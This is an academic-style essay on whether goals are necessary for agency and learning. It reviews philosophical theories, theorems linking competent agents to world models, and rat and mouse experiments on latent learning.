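3. It learns this partly because the state goes with red pellets.

The thermostat doesn't meet the conditions for having goals of its own, because it never learned its response to the cold. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, doesn't meet them either.

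The image classifier AlexNet, however, does meet Dretske's conditions. A certain pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connects that pattern to the label "panda" because of that correlation. Butlin thinks AlexNet clearly isn't pursuing anything, so he concludes that Dretske's conditions are incomplete.

1. To have a goal, a system must do some things because of what they lead to.
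2. It can come to do so only through a process that includes learning, responds to how the system's outputs affect its later inputs, and promotes some kind of feedback over a whole episode.
3. Reinforcement learning is such a process. Supervised learning isn't, because it compares each output with the right answer and takes no account of what comes next.
4. So reinforcement learning produces systems with goals, and supervised learning doesn't.

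The second step, which requires learning, matters most. A robot whose programmer worked out the route through a particular maze makes each turn because of where it leads, but Butlin doesn't count the robot as an agent because it never learned to do this. For the same reason, a chess program that searches ahead using rules and scores supplied by its programmers has no goal, while one that learned to play through rewarded games has one. Butlin leaves biological cases for later work, but a bacterium whose responses are all inborn would seem to have no goals either. Reinforcement learners keep their goals after engineers freeze their weights, because their past learning still explains what they do.

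A system's history can be hard to infer from its behaviour. Suppose someone records what a reinforcement learner does in every situation and uses supervised learning to train a second system to do the same. The two behave identically, but Butlin holds that only the first has goals, because the explanations for their behaviour differ. The first acts as it does because similar actions led to reward, whereas the second does so because those actions were in its training data. He similarly holds that a perfect replica of an adult human that formed by chance in a swamp wouldn't immediately be an agent. This view is hard to accept for anyone who attributes goals in order to predict behaviour, since the same predictions hold for the mimic.

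On this theory, a language model has no goals after pretraining because it has had no chance to learn to exploit the effects of its predictions. Looking ahead to the words that might follow wouldn't count as having a goal if the model did so only to get the next word right.

Training on rewarded tasks can change this. Suppose developers give the model a faulty program to repair. It runs the program, reads the error message, changes a line and runs the program again. It gets a reward only if the program passes its tests at the end. The first command brings no immediate reward, but it determines what the model sees next, and training can make the model more likely to issue that command because of what it leads to. This appears to meet Butlin's condition.

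Whether a chatbot trained only on people's ratings of single answers is an agent is less clear, because it depends on what counts as one output. Butlin's theory therefore needs a reference frame too. If each token is an output, the early tokens affect the model's later inputs and the reward comes at the end of the episode, as in a game. If the whole answer is one output, the next prompt doesn't depend on it, so the task is more like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Butlin says that systems built for such problems are generally not agents.

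Much of what a language-model agent can do comes from pretraining, which further complicates the question of whether it has goals. Butlin thinks that reinforcement learners become agents gradually, as learning comes to explain more of their outputs. By the same reasoning, a language model may be pursuing a goal when it repairs code but not when it finishes a nursery rhyme. A smaller model trained only to copy the first model's transcripts might repair code nearly as well without having any goals.

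When Butlin says a system has a goal, he means that its actions succeed or fail by a standard, which is reward over the episode. He doesn't claim that the system has the goal in mind. The repairing model could have a goal in this sense whether it represents passing the tests, earning the reward or neither, so his theory doesn't settle Turner's question of what a trained model pursues.

### Organisms and their stakes

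In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde look instead at how a system maintains itself. They set three conditions for an agent: it defines its own individuality, it is an active source of its interaction with its environment, and it regulates this interaction according to some norm.

The first condition is that a system marks itself off from its surroundings, without needing an observer to draw the boundary. A table, a pen, a computer and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it convenient to group them. A robot's parts are physically joined, but it counts as one thing with one job largely because its designer thinks of it that way. If every agent needed an observer to mark it off, that observer would be an agent who needed another observer, and so on forever. Living things avoid this regress because they mark themselves off. This is a good argument that some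 systems must have boundaries of their own, but it doesn't show that every agent must.

Barandiaran and colleagues find the second condition surprisingly hard to state. A cell that pumps ions across its membrane is doing something, while a cell that bursts because water floods in is not. The first cell supplies the energy for the process, but that does not seem to be required, because gliding towards a target seems to be something a bird does even though the wind supplies nearly all the energy.

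Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) define an agent as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates how it interacts with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself. A bacterium fits this definition well. It will eventually stop existing if it fails to find sugar, so its behaviour has a standard that no designer or observer had to supply. By contrast, a thermostat set to the wrong temperature and a chess program that loses a game both carry on as before.

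*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) argues that agency and cognition are "fundamentally not computational". Before an organism can reason about a problem, it has to pick out what is relevant from everything it could attend to. Jaeger and colleagues think organisms can do this because they have to keep themselves alive, whereas an algorithm starts with a problem someone else has already defined.

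Goals help determine what is relevant, but it isn't obvious that they can come only from the need to survive. Once a chess program's task is to win, most legal moves are irrelevant, whoever set the task. People also pursue goals that work against their survival, and a hunger striker's goal is clearly their own. Perhaps only living things can form such goals, but that needs a separate argument.

Barandiaran and colleagues don't restrict agency to living things. A language-model agent that earned money to rent its own servers, and moved to new ones when the old ones failed, would come closer to meeting their definition than one that relies on a company to keep its hardware running.

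The researcher Sahil has a related doubt about whether computers can care about themselves. Demski (2025), in *What, if not agency?*, explains it with the example of a person whose brain is copied into a simulation. A living person cares about keeping their body at a safe temperature. The simulated person would run the same computation but care about the temperature of a virtual body, while the processor that keeps them in existence might be overheating. Their care would no longer be directed at what they depend on to exist, which counts against the usual argument that a computer running the same computation as a brain has the same beliefs and desires.

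One could tell the simulated person about the processor, but Sahil expects this not to be enough. He compares an AI that tries to protect itself to a person who can't feel pain, who may know what to do but lacks the motivation to do it. Demski thinks it would take only a little work to redirect the simulated person's concern to the processor. He also notes that people who can't feel pain may come to harm because they don't know they are injured, rather than because they don't care. One reader suggested training an AI on signals such as processor temperature and battery health, with objectives that make those signals matter.

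Sahil's example is also a weaker argument about goals in general than it may look. The simulated person wants the virtual room to be warm and can fail to warm it, so the person has a goal, even if it is a poor one for something that runs on a processor.

### Agency by degrees

Dung avoids a single test by scoring systems on five dimensions.

- **Goal-directedness** is aiming for some state in many kinds of situation and maintaining it when something disturbs it. A bacterium has a little of this, but a pocket calculator has none, because there is no state that it keeps seeking out. More demanding forms require a system to represent how valuable outcomes are and which actions lead to them.
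- **Autonomy** is being able to start acting without anyone's prompting and, at higher levels, relying on what one has learned more than on what a designer put in. ChatGPT starts only when someone sends it a message.
- **Efficacy** is affecting the world without someone else's help. A language model that only produces text has very little. So, Dung accepts, does a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes.
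- **Planning** is making decisions that depend on one another over a long period. Like Butlin, Dung requires the system to have learned what leads to what.
- **Intentionality** is acting for reasons, which Dung thinks a system can do if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them.

Goal-directedness is the most basic of the five dimensions. A robot that moved entirely at random might start by itself and knock things over without help, but it would not be acting independently in any interesting sense, because it would not be trying to do anything. Dung also says there isn't always an answer to which of two systems is more of an agent, because one is more of an agent overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some.

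| Where the goal comes from | Thermostat | Chess program | Bacterium | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness for prediction | Barely has one | Has one | Has a simple one | Has one |
| History of learning | None | Has one if it learned from rewarded play | None, if its responses are inborn | Has one after training on suitable rewarded tasks |
| Self-maintenance | None | None | Has one | None while people maintain it |
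| Dung's dimensions | At most slightly goal-directed | Goal-directed; plans only if it learned to | Goal-directed, autonomous and effective, but doesn't plan | Goal-directed and may plan, but usually waits for a request |

The historical and biological theories disagree most sharply about the last two columns. If a goal is an outcome that behaviour aims at and can miss, the agent repairing a program has one, even though nothing bad happens to it when the tests fail. The biological theories seem better suited to the separate question of whether success matters to the system. The most generous standard is to count a system as having goals whenever doing so helps predict its behaviour, and researchers have begun to turn this standard into numerical measures of goal-directedness.

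### Whether learning has to come first

In *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, Räz (2016) reverses the claim that learning requires an agent's goals. He argues that nothing is an agent until it has learned, because an agent must control what it does and can gain that control only by learning.

Räz's example is a simple program that defends a line against an attacker. Before each move, the attacker shows an arrow pointing left or right, and the defender has to step the same way to block the attack. At first the defender moves at random, whichever arrow it is shown. Each successful block earns a reward, which makes the same response to the same arrow more likely next time. Räz compares this learner with two other programs. One has the correct responses built in and blocks every attack, and the other always moves at random and blocks half. He thinks neither is an agent, because everything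 they do is due either to their designers or to chance. The learner's habits are its own, at least in a rudimentary way, because it acquired them through its dealings with the attacker.

If the arrows reversed their meaning after 250 rounds, the program with built-in responses would be wrong every time from then on, while the learner could recover. Versions of the learner that forget faster recover sooner, but they do less well while the meaning stays the same. The designers still chose the learner's structure, its learning rule and what earns a reward, so how much of its behaviour is its own is a matter of judgement.

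Together with a strict goal requirement, Räz's claim makes a circle:

1. Nothing can learn unless it has a goal of its own.
2. Only an agent has goals of its own.
3. Nothing is an agent until it has learned.

If all three were true, nothing could start learning. Two things can depend on each other without a problem if they begin together, as buying and selling do, but Räz requires learning to come before agency. Supposing that agency arrives gradually, with a little agency supporting a little learning, doesn't help much, because the first bit of learning would still have to happen without any agency.

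Räz's example of the defender suggests that we should give up the first claim. In the opening rounds the defender isn't yet an agent, but it must already be learning or it would never improve. It improves by a standard its designers set when they decided to reward blocking. One could instead reject the third claim and say that a newborn baby's hunger is already a goal of its own, and that the baby learns in order to satisfy it. Räz would disagree, since he thinks that people aren't agents when they are born. Whoever is right about babies, anyone who accepts the strict goal requirement has to reject either Räz's claim or the second one, which Butlin accepts.

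### Borrowed goals

In *General Intelligence Requires Autonomous, Cognitive, Intentional Agents*, Kugele and Franklin (2020) argue that generally intelligent systems will probably need to be able to pursue "their own agendas". But a servant might run a large house, keeping the accounts, finding a plumber on a Sunday and learning enough Italian to deal with her employer's cousins, without having any views on how a house should be run. If her employer took up beekeeping, she would study bees. It would be strange to call her unintelligent because the goals are her employer's.

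A human servant presumably has goals of her own, such as earning her wages, and one could say she adopts her employer's goals to achieve her own. A machine needn't have any such motive. A language-model agent could do nothing until someone sent it a request, carry out that request with great skill, and then stop.

A defender might answer that the agent makes the request its own by pursuing it. This is a reasonable use of "own", but it means that any goal a system pursues is its own, wherever the goal came from. A machine that gets all its goals from its users would then have goals of its own, so it would no longer be a problem case.

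Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, thinks that where a system's goals came from does matter. Suppose a program monitors people's mental health and, when it is uncertain, overestimates the risk that they will harm themselves. This makes sense if the aim is to encourage people to seek help, but the designers chose that aim. Any goals the program sets for itself are sub-goals of the ones it was given. Popa concludes that we shouldn't hold such systems morally responsible for what they do. That could be right without making them any less intelligent, just as a servant can be clever at beekeeping even though her employer chose the hobby.

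The servant has her employer's goals to pursue, so her example doesn't show that intelligence needs no goals at all. But suppose a machine does her job, the employer dies, and for a week nobody asks it to do anything. The machine might then have no goals, not even borrowed ones. If intelligence is an ability to achieve goals, we would still need to mention goals to describe what the machine could do. But it would be just as intelligent as before, since it could run another house just as well.

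## Theorems connecting goals with knowledge of the world

Several researchers have tried to prove that anything that reliably achieves goals in a world must contain a model of that world, meaning an internal structure that lets it predict what will happen, including the results of its own actions. For example, a machine that could run any house would have to know a lot about houses. These proofs assume that a system can achieve goals and conclude that it has knowledge. Showing that learning or intelligence requires goals would take an argument in the other direction, from learning or intelligence to goals.

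### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In their setting, a good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) states their result precisely: among the regulators that do this best, the simplest respond to each state of the system in one fixed way. Conant and Ashby counted this pattern of responses as a model.

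The proof supports a much weaker claim than the one in the title. Suppose a fan running at the same speed all year keeps a cellar's humidity as steady as possible. Responding to all weather in the same way is a fixed pattern, so the fan qualifies as a model of the weather. The theorem also excludes equally effective regulators that are needlessly complicated. Its standard for a good regulator is that outcomes are predictable, not that they are desirable, so a pump that flooded the cellar to the ceiling every day would count as excellent. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

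Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a different theorem to replace it. They start with a "good set" of states for the regulator to maintain, such as room temperatures between 19 and 25 degrees. If the regulator can stay within the good set, an observer can always interpret its internal states as beliefs about its environment that update consistently as signals come in. The fan has only one internal state, so it would have one unchanging belief, roughly that the fan can cope with the weather. Virgo and colleagues accept that some models are this trivial. They also say that the observer supplies the good set, so both the model and the goal are part of a stance like Dennett's.

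### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a more informative result. Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and an agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees which state it is in. An examiner gives the agent a goal instead of rewards, and the agent's policy returns an action for each combination of goal and history.

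The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states now, at the next step or eventually. A more complex goal can be a sequence of these sub-goals, or several alternative sequences, any one of which is enough. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs on a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

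For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any policy could have. The failure rate δ measures regret, or how far the agent falls short of the best possible policy. If the best policy would succeed with the machine or the engineer 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the robot must succeed at least 72% of the time.

The proof is a procedure for working out the environment's probabilities from what the agent chooses. Suppose a robot stands in a corridor by a door that sticks, and each push opens the door with probability 0.7. An examiner who doesn't know this number gives the robot a choice between two goals:

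- Flash a green light, then push the door ten times, with at most k of the pushes opening it.
- Flash a red light, then push the door ten times, with more than k of the pushes opening it.

After each push the robot returns to the corridor. It can't influence whether the door opens, so it is choosing a side of a bet. The colour of the light shows its choice, so the examiner doesn't have to wait for the pushes.

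The examiner then raises k one step at a time. When k is 6, the door has a 65% chance of opening more than six times, so a perfect robot flashes red. When k is 7, the door has a 62% chance of opening at most seven times, so the robot switches to green. The examiner takes the value of k at the switch, subtracts a half and divides by the number of pushes, which gives an estimate of 0.65.

A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may take the worse side of a close bet, so it could switch at 6, 7 or 8. But it couldn't switch at 5. The door has only a 15% chance of opening at most five times and an 85% chance of opening more often, so flashing green would give the robot less than half the best chance of success.

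Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate is never more than this:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate. A goal with ten pushes has depth 21, because the light is one sub-goal and each push adds two, one for being in the corridor and pushing and one for the result. If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the bound is √(0.42/18), or about 0.15. With a hundred pushes, the depth is 201 and the bound falls to √(0.42/180), or about 0.05. Making the estimate ten times as accurate takes about a hundred times the depth.

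The bound is less informative for rare events. If one push in a hundred breaks the handle, the bound at depth 201 is slightly more than 0.01, the probability of a break. An agent could therefore be very competent without knowing that the handle can break.

The proof uses peculiar goals, such as having a door open at most seven times out of ten. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calls this class of goals unnatural. It is not very surprising that an agent good at betting on a door knows how often the door opens. But the proof makes no assumptions about how the agent works inside, and the number of goals it needs for each probability is only about equal to the depth. Richens and colleagues think many other sets of tasks would probably work too.

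The theorem shows that an agent contains a model only in the sense that its policy determines the probabilities. It does not show that the agent uses them to plan. A printed table that listed the right colour of light for every k would contain the door's probability in this sense, just as a long enough table could hold Block's imaginary conversation.

### Agents that look one step ahead

The bound is uninformative for goals of depth 1, so Richens and colleagues proved a separate theorem about myopic agents, which care only about what happens immediately after their next action. They found that even a perfect myopic agent's choices put no limit on any of the environment's probabilities.

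Suppose a myopic agent can press one of two buttons to turn on a lamp, and it always presses the left one. The left button might work 90% of the time and the right one 80%, or the left might work 2% of the time and the right 1%, or they might work equally often. The agent needs to know only that the left button works at least as often as the right, which isn't enough to predict how often the lamp will come on. A myopic agent may still have a world model, but it doesn't need one.

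*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) uses simpler bets that make it easier to see why longer goals reveal more. An examiner offers the robot a choice between opening the door on each of its first three pushes and failing on its first push. If each push has a 0.7 chance of opening the door, the chances are 0.7³ = 0.343 and 0.3, so a perfect robot chooses the three openings. If it needs four openings in a row, the chance drops to 0.24 and the robot chooses the single failure. Both choices can be right only if the door's probability of opening is between about 0.68 and 0.72. An examiner can't set up this comparison with one-step goals, because it depends on how chances multiply over a sequence of pushes.

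Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, as long as δ is below 0.5. In the bets on ten pushes, a robot that picked its light by tossing a coin would succeed half the time, whatever k is. That is always at least half of the best possible chance, but no one could learn anything about the door from the coin tosses.

Another extension covers agents that can't see everything. It implies that even a robot to which every place looks the same might have to contain a model of its environment. Such a robot can do as well as possible on the bets by flashing the right light and then moving at random, because sooner or later it will have pushed the door ten times. It never finds out whether it has succeeded, but it needs the right odds to pick the right light. Cifuentes points out that this result depends on the robot having unlimited time and on the examiner stating the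 goals in terms of what really happens. If the goals were only about what the robot observes, a robot that couldn't tell any places apart could perform perfectly while knowing nothing about the world behind its observations.

### Uneven competence and single goals

Real agents are good at some things and bad at others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that this is a serious problem for the theorem's main assumption. They consider agents that choose each action using only the current state and the goal. For any failure rate below 1, a suboptimal agent of this kind will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. Shortfalls can compound, so an agent that does 90% as well as possible at one task does only about 35% as well as possible at ten such tasks in a row.

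They therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, where a transition is a particular result of a particular action in a particular state. In one experiment, they placed a key and a door in a 625-cell maze at locations where the agent had passed this check, and a pen and some paper at locations where it had failed. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but when its task was to write on the paper, it often went in loops. A practical drawback of the check is that the examiner must already know the true probability or have a good estimate of it.

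Lu and colleagues also show why an agent's choices alone can't establish that its beliefs about the world are true. If an agent is incompetent, one can construct a false model of the world in which its behaviour would be competent. For example, a robot that keeps pushing at a wall looks sensible if we suppose that walls open. We can infer from its choices at most that it acts as if it believes this. To conclude that an agent's belief is true, we also need evidence that the agent succeeds in the actual environment.

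Many agents pursue only one goal, so Harwood and colleagues calculate how much the best policy for a single reward reveals about the environment. This amount, in bits, is the number of states multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. With three states and two actions, there are 2³ = 8 policies that assign one action to each state. If every set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand, each policy is equally likely to be best. Learning which is best therefore rules out seven-eighths of the possibilities, which amounts to 3 bits of information. With 20 states and 5 actions, an agent can pursue one goal perfectly with only a rough model of its environment, because the best policy provides about 46 bits and a full description needs 1,900 separate probabilities.

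This result holds whichever states the agent is rewarded for reaching, as long as some are worth more than others. If all states are worth the same, every policy is optimal, so we can't infer anything about the environment from a policy being optimal. An agent with no preferences could still have a complete map of its surroundings, but it would have no reason to go anywhere.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study an agent that could be in any of several environments and has to work out which from experience. Suppose the agent will reach the same junction in two of these environments, and has to turn left in one and right in the other. They prove that a nearly optimal agent's memory must differ between the two environments when it gets there. The theorem doesn't require the agent to remember differences that never affect what it should do. An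 examiner can decode the local transition probabilities from the agent's memory only if the memory is also good enough to predict how well each action would serve a range of extra goals about the next step.

### One maze with two descriptions

If an agent needs to remember only what affects its choices, its goals help determine which situations it can treat as the same. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* develops this idea into a theory, drawing on the Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who lived around the seventh century. In his view, different objects count as cups because they can all serve someone who wants a drink, not because of any similarity in the objects themselves.

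In this theory, an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. A goal is a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, and distributions ranked equally make up one "telic state", from the Greek word for purpose. The ranking covers distributions because the agent or its environment may be partly unpredictable.

Consider a maze with a fork at the entrance and another fork at the end of each branch. The two inner forks look alike.

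| Route | What is there | Hungry rat | Thirsty rat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then left | Food | Success | Failure |
| Left, then right | Water | Failure | Success |
| Right, then left | Food | Success | Failure |
| Right, then right | Nothing | Failure | Failure |

The hungry rat can sort the four routes into two pairs by their second turn. If someone puts it down at either inner fork, it can turn left without knowing which fork it is at. The thirsty rat has to separate one route from the other three. It should turn right at the left-hand inner fork and go back at the other, so it needs to know which fork it is at.

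The same thing happens when outcomes are probabilistic. A rat that turns at random at every fork finds food half the time, and so does a rat that always goes left first and then turns at random. These two habits belong to the same telic state for a hungry rat but to different ones for a thirsty rat, because the first leads to water a quarter of the time and the second half the time.

A rat that is hungry on some days and thirsty on others needs three categories, since it can still treat the two routes to food as the same. If a cat starts to sleep next to one of the food dishes, the rat needs all four. With more goals, the rat can ignore fewer differences, and its description of the maze comes closer to a full map. This fits the theorems, in which the required model goes from partial for one goal to detailed for many.

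A description that suits one goal can hinder an agent when its goal changes. The hungry rat that has stopped distinguishing the inner forks will struggle to find water when it gets thirsty, whereas a rat with a full map needs only a new plan. In *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024) propose a way for an agent to keep its description usable. They assume that an agent can change its policy only by a limited amount at a time. They call a description telic-controllable if the agent can reach every state in it through a finite series of such changes.

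In the paper's example, an agent takes 30 random steps along a line, starting from 0. It wants to end up in a region centred on 2 and avoid one centred on −2. At first, it can reach the state it wants with one permitted change of policy. When the target moves from 2 to 2.5, the required change becomes too large. The algorithm then makes the agent's description finer by adding an intermediate state, which the agent can reach first and use as a starting point for the next change. This makes the agent more adaptable but gives it more states to keep track of.

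This is good evidence that goals shape how agents divide up the world, but weaker evidence that agents need goals to learn about it. The second column of the table is the same for both rats, and a rat doesn't discover where the water is by becoming thirsty. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* assumes that the agent has a fixed model of its environment, and deliberately leaves aside how the agent acquired it. The rat could also sort the forks without a goal, by what it would find after each turn, and this would separate the two inner forks even if the rat were neither hungry nor thirsty.

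### Why a world model does not imply a goal

The theorems show that an agent competent at enough goals has a world model, or at least a policy from which someone could extract one. They don't show that everything with a world model has goals. Richens and colleagues note that an agent could have a world model and still do badly at its goals because it plans badly.

Now suppose a program does no planning and only answers questions about what will happen in the robot's building. It correctly answers that pushing the door will open it 70% of the time, and it is equally accurate about every other action. The program has a perfect world model but never chooses an action in the building. An engineer could build a competent agent by adding a planner that uses the program's answers, but this would not make the answers more accurate.

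The theorems don't require the agent to have goals of its own. An examiner gives it one goal after another, and the agent must be willing to bet on either side. The ideal subject adopts each goal it is given. An agent with a fixed desire for the door to open would make a poor subject, because it might make the same bet every time, whatever it knew about the door.

The theorems also don't establish that learning and intelligence require an agent's connection to the world, although Richens and colleagues say that a general agent "must have learned" its model. Their proof concerns only the agent's policy, not where the policy came from. An engineer who knew all the probabilities could have written it by hand. Unless the agent is extraordinarily lucky, the information in the policy must come from somewhere, but it could come through the engineer's connection to the world rather than the agent's.

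Their experiment is more directly relevant to learning. They generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions and let agents wander through it at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps. Each agent built a model from what it saw. The experimenters gave the agents goals only after this, and the agents pursued them by planning with their models. The experimenters then used a simplified version of the recovery procedure to estimate the environment's probabilities from the agents' choices. For the deepest goals they tried, the average error was 0.155 for agents that had wandered for 500 steps and 0.031 for those that had wandered for 10,000. The procedure worked well on average even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition.

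These agents seem to have learned about their environment before they had any goals in it. A defender of the goal requirement could say that the experimenters wanted accurate models, but that goal wasn't the agents' own. The defender could instead say that the models became knowledge only when the agents began to plan with them. But then an agent would have learned nothing in 10,000 steps and everything when it received its first goal, although its model hadn't changed.

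The wandering agents had no aim, but they could try different actions and see what followed from each. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an agent can learn such a model just by watching.

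## Experiments on learning without reward or action

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put hungry rats into a maze of 14 T-shaped junctions and counted their wrong turns. One group found food at the end of the maze every day, another never did, and a third found it every day but only from day 11.

The rats that always found food made steadily fewer errors, and those that never found any improved only a little. The third group did about as badly as the rats without food until day 11. On day 12, after a single meal in the maze, they made about as few errors as the rats that had always found food. A textbook figure from Macmillan shows them making slightly fewer over the last week. They are unlikely to have learned the way through 14 junctions from one meal, so they had probably learned much of the layout earlier without showing it. Psychologists call this latent learning.

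Some leading psychologists of the time thought that nothing could be learned without reward. Clark Hull held that an animal learns a response only when it occurs together with something that reduces a drive, such as hunger (Croake, 1963, *The Effect of Unrewarded Exploration Upon Maze Learning in Rats*). Tolman thought that animals learn what leads to what, and that a reward mainly gives them a reason to use what they know. Hull's theory is close to the causal reading of the goal requirement, on which goals make learning possible.

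The evidence for latent learning is less clear than the usual summary suggests. Two of Tolman and Honzik's groups came from one study and the third from another. Reynolds failed to replicate the result of a similar 1929 experiment, as did Meehl and MacCorquodale, though they used dry pellets where the original had used wet mash. Croake lists several other studies that found latent learning.

### Whether the maze was really unrewarded

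The rats may have had a reward that the experimenters didn't intend. *Tell me why*, an article about memory, suggests that getting out of the maze was a small reward for rats that never found food. *Returning to home cage serves as an effective reward for maze learning* (Taniuchi, Ohgi and Nishikawa, 2019) found that rats that could walk straight from the end of a maze into their home cage learned it about as well as hungry rats that got food. Rats that an experimenter lifted out did significantly worse. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (2006), Jensen reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and counted as an error any claim that these experiments show unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement.

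Buxton, whose work Croake describes, tried to remove the reward of going home after reaching the end of a maze. He let rats spend three nights in the maze, but put them in and took them out at various points. He then put each hungry rat in the goal box, let it eat a few bites, and moved it to the entrance. These rats still did better than a comparison group at finding their way back to the food.

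Seward's experiment is also hard to explain by a reward for leaving. His rats explored a maze for half an hour on each of three days. On the fourth day, he put each rat directly into one of the end boxes, where it found food for the first time, and then returned it to the start. Almost all took the correct path, while rats that hadn't explored the maze chose no better than chance. In a similar experiment, Strain let rats explore a row of six compartments and then gave them a shock in a detached copy of one end. When he put them back, 53 out of 80 moved away from that end, compared with about 40 expected by chance. These rats had no reason to learn how to avoid that end while they were exploring.

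These results make it unlikely that the rats learned only because of food or escape, but the rats may have had some other reason to explore. Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, gave 20 mice free access to a maze with 63 junctions for one night. Ten were thirsty and could get water only at one place deep inside the maze. The other ten had food and water in their cage and nothing obvious to gain from the maze. The thirsty mice spent 47% of their time in the maze, and the others spent 44%. The thirsty mice kept exploring other parts of the maze even after they had learned the way to the water.

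If exploring is a goal in its own right, latent learning shows that animals can learn without a particular reward, but not that they can learn without a goal. However, it isn't clear that the mice were trying to learn. Rosenberg and colleagues found that simple rules about which way to turn at each junction explained most of the exploration, without requiring a mouse to remember every place it had visited. An animal that followed such rules could learn a lot about a maze without aiming to.

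Curiosity is also a much weaker requirement than Hull's. A curious rat learns every route, including the one that will later lead to food, so its curiosity can explain why it learns but not why it would learn one route rather than another.

### Learning a map before there is a reward

An artificial agent can do what Tolman's rats seemed to do, and we know exactly what it stores. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, simulated agents that learn which places tend to follow which. For each state and action, the agent estimates how often it will visit every other state afterwards, counting later visits for less. If some states turn out to bring rewards, it can work out the value of an action directly:

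Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, s′, a) × R(s′)

M(s, s′, a) is the expected number of discounted visits to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and R(s′) is the reward there. The sum is over all states.

In the maze from the earlier example, food worth 10 lies beyond a corridor on the left and a crumb worth 1 lies on the right. If the agent first explores the maze empty, with a discount of 0.9 per step, it learns that turning left leads to 0.9 discounted visits to the corridor and 0.81 to the place beyond it. Turning right leads to 0.9 discounted visits to the right end. While every reward is zero, both turns have a value of zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

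Then the food and the crumb appear. Once the agent learns what each is worth, the left turn has a value of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and the right turn has a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. After two runs to the food, the agent in the earlier example, which learned only from rewards, valued the left turn at just 2.25.

In the simulations, agents had 50 trials without a reward and then 50 with one. They reached the goal sooner than agents that got the reward from their first trial. The benefit was largest when each unrewarded trial ended where the reward would later be, and smaller when the agents wandered for a fixed time or their trials ended somewhere else. The agent's estimates depend on how it behaved while forming them, so its exploration matters even though it brings no reward.

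Rats sometimes show a similar pattern. Menezes and colleagues describe an experiment in which Sutherland and Linggard trained rats to swim to a hidden platform. Rats that had previously learned a wrong location for the platform were slower at first than rats new to the pool, but soon overtook them, which suggests they had also learned something about the pool itself. The evidence from mazes is less clear. Menezes and colleagues cite a study in which rats benefited more from exploration that ended at the future food site than from exploration that could end anywhere, but Croake describes a nearly identical study in which the differences were not significant.

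The simulated agents received no reward for exploring, so curiosity can't explain what they learned. They were trained to predict accurately, but none of their actions were aimed at making their predictions more accurate.

### Exposure without a task

Experiments on perception come closer to separating learning from reward in animals. Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, had mice run through virtual corridors with patterns such as leaves or circles on the walls. Thirsty mice could get water in one corridor but not the other, and after about two weeks they licked in anticipation only in the corridor with water. Other mice ran through the same corridors for similar periods but weren't thirsty and never got water.

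The researchers recorded from as many as 90,000 neurons at once. In one region of the visual cortex, many neurons came to respond selectively to one pattern or the other in both rewarded and unrewarded mice. This didn't happen in mice that had seen only gratings on the walls, so running in virtual reality wasn't enough to cause it. The main difference between the rewarded and unrewarded mice was a signal further forward in the visual cortex, which built up before the water arrived and appeared only in the rewarded mice. The mice therefore learned what the corridors looked like whether or not they were rewarded, and the learning that depended on the reward seems to have been mostly about the reward.

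The main comparison included only four rewarded and nine unrewarded mice. But in a further experiment, unrewarded experience also sped up later learning of a task, so the changes in the brain seem to have been useful. In *Passive exposure to task-relevant stimuli enhances categorization learning* (2024), mice that passively heard sounds learned to sort them faster. It made no difference whether they heard the sounds before training began or between training sessions.

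The mice didn't have to respond to these sounds, so this is good evidence that animals can learn without acting on what they are learning about. It doesn't fully rule out a role for goals, because a mouse may listen to a new sound in case it means danger, and no experiment can easily remove every goal a healthy animal has.

### The kitten carousel

A 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein seems to show that action matters for learning. They raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark and let them see only while in a kind of carousel. One kitten in each pair walked around in a harness, and its movements pulled the other, which sat in a small carriage, along a matching path. The two kittens therefore saw much the same things, but only one controlled what it saw.

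Held and Hein then tested how well the kittens used their eyes. The kittens that had walked stretched out their paws as a surface came near, blinked at approaching objects and avoided an apparent drop under a sheet of glass. The kittens that had been passengers failed these tests.

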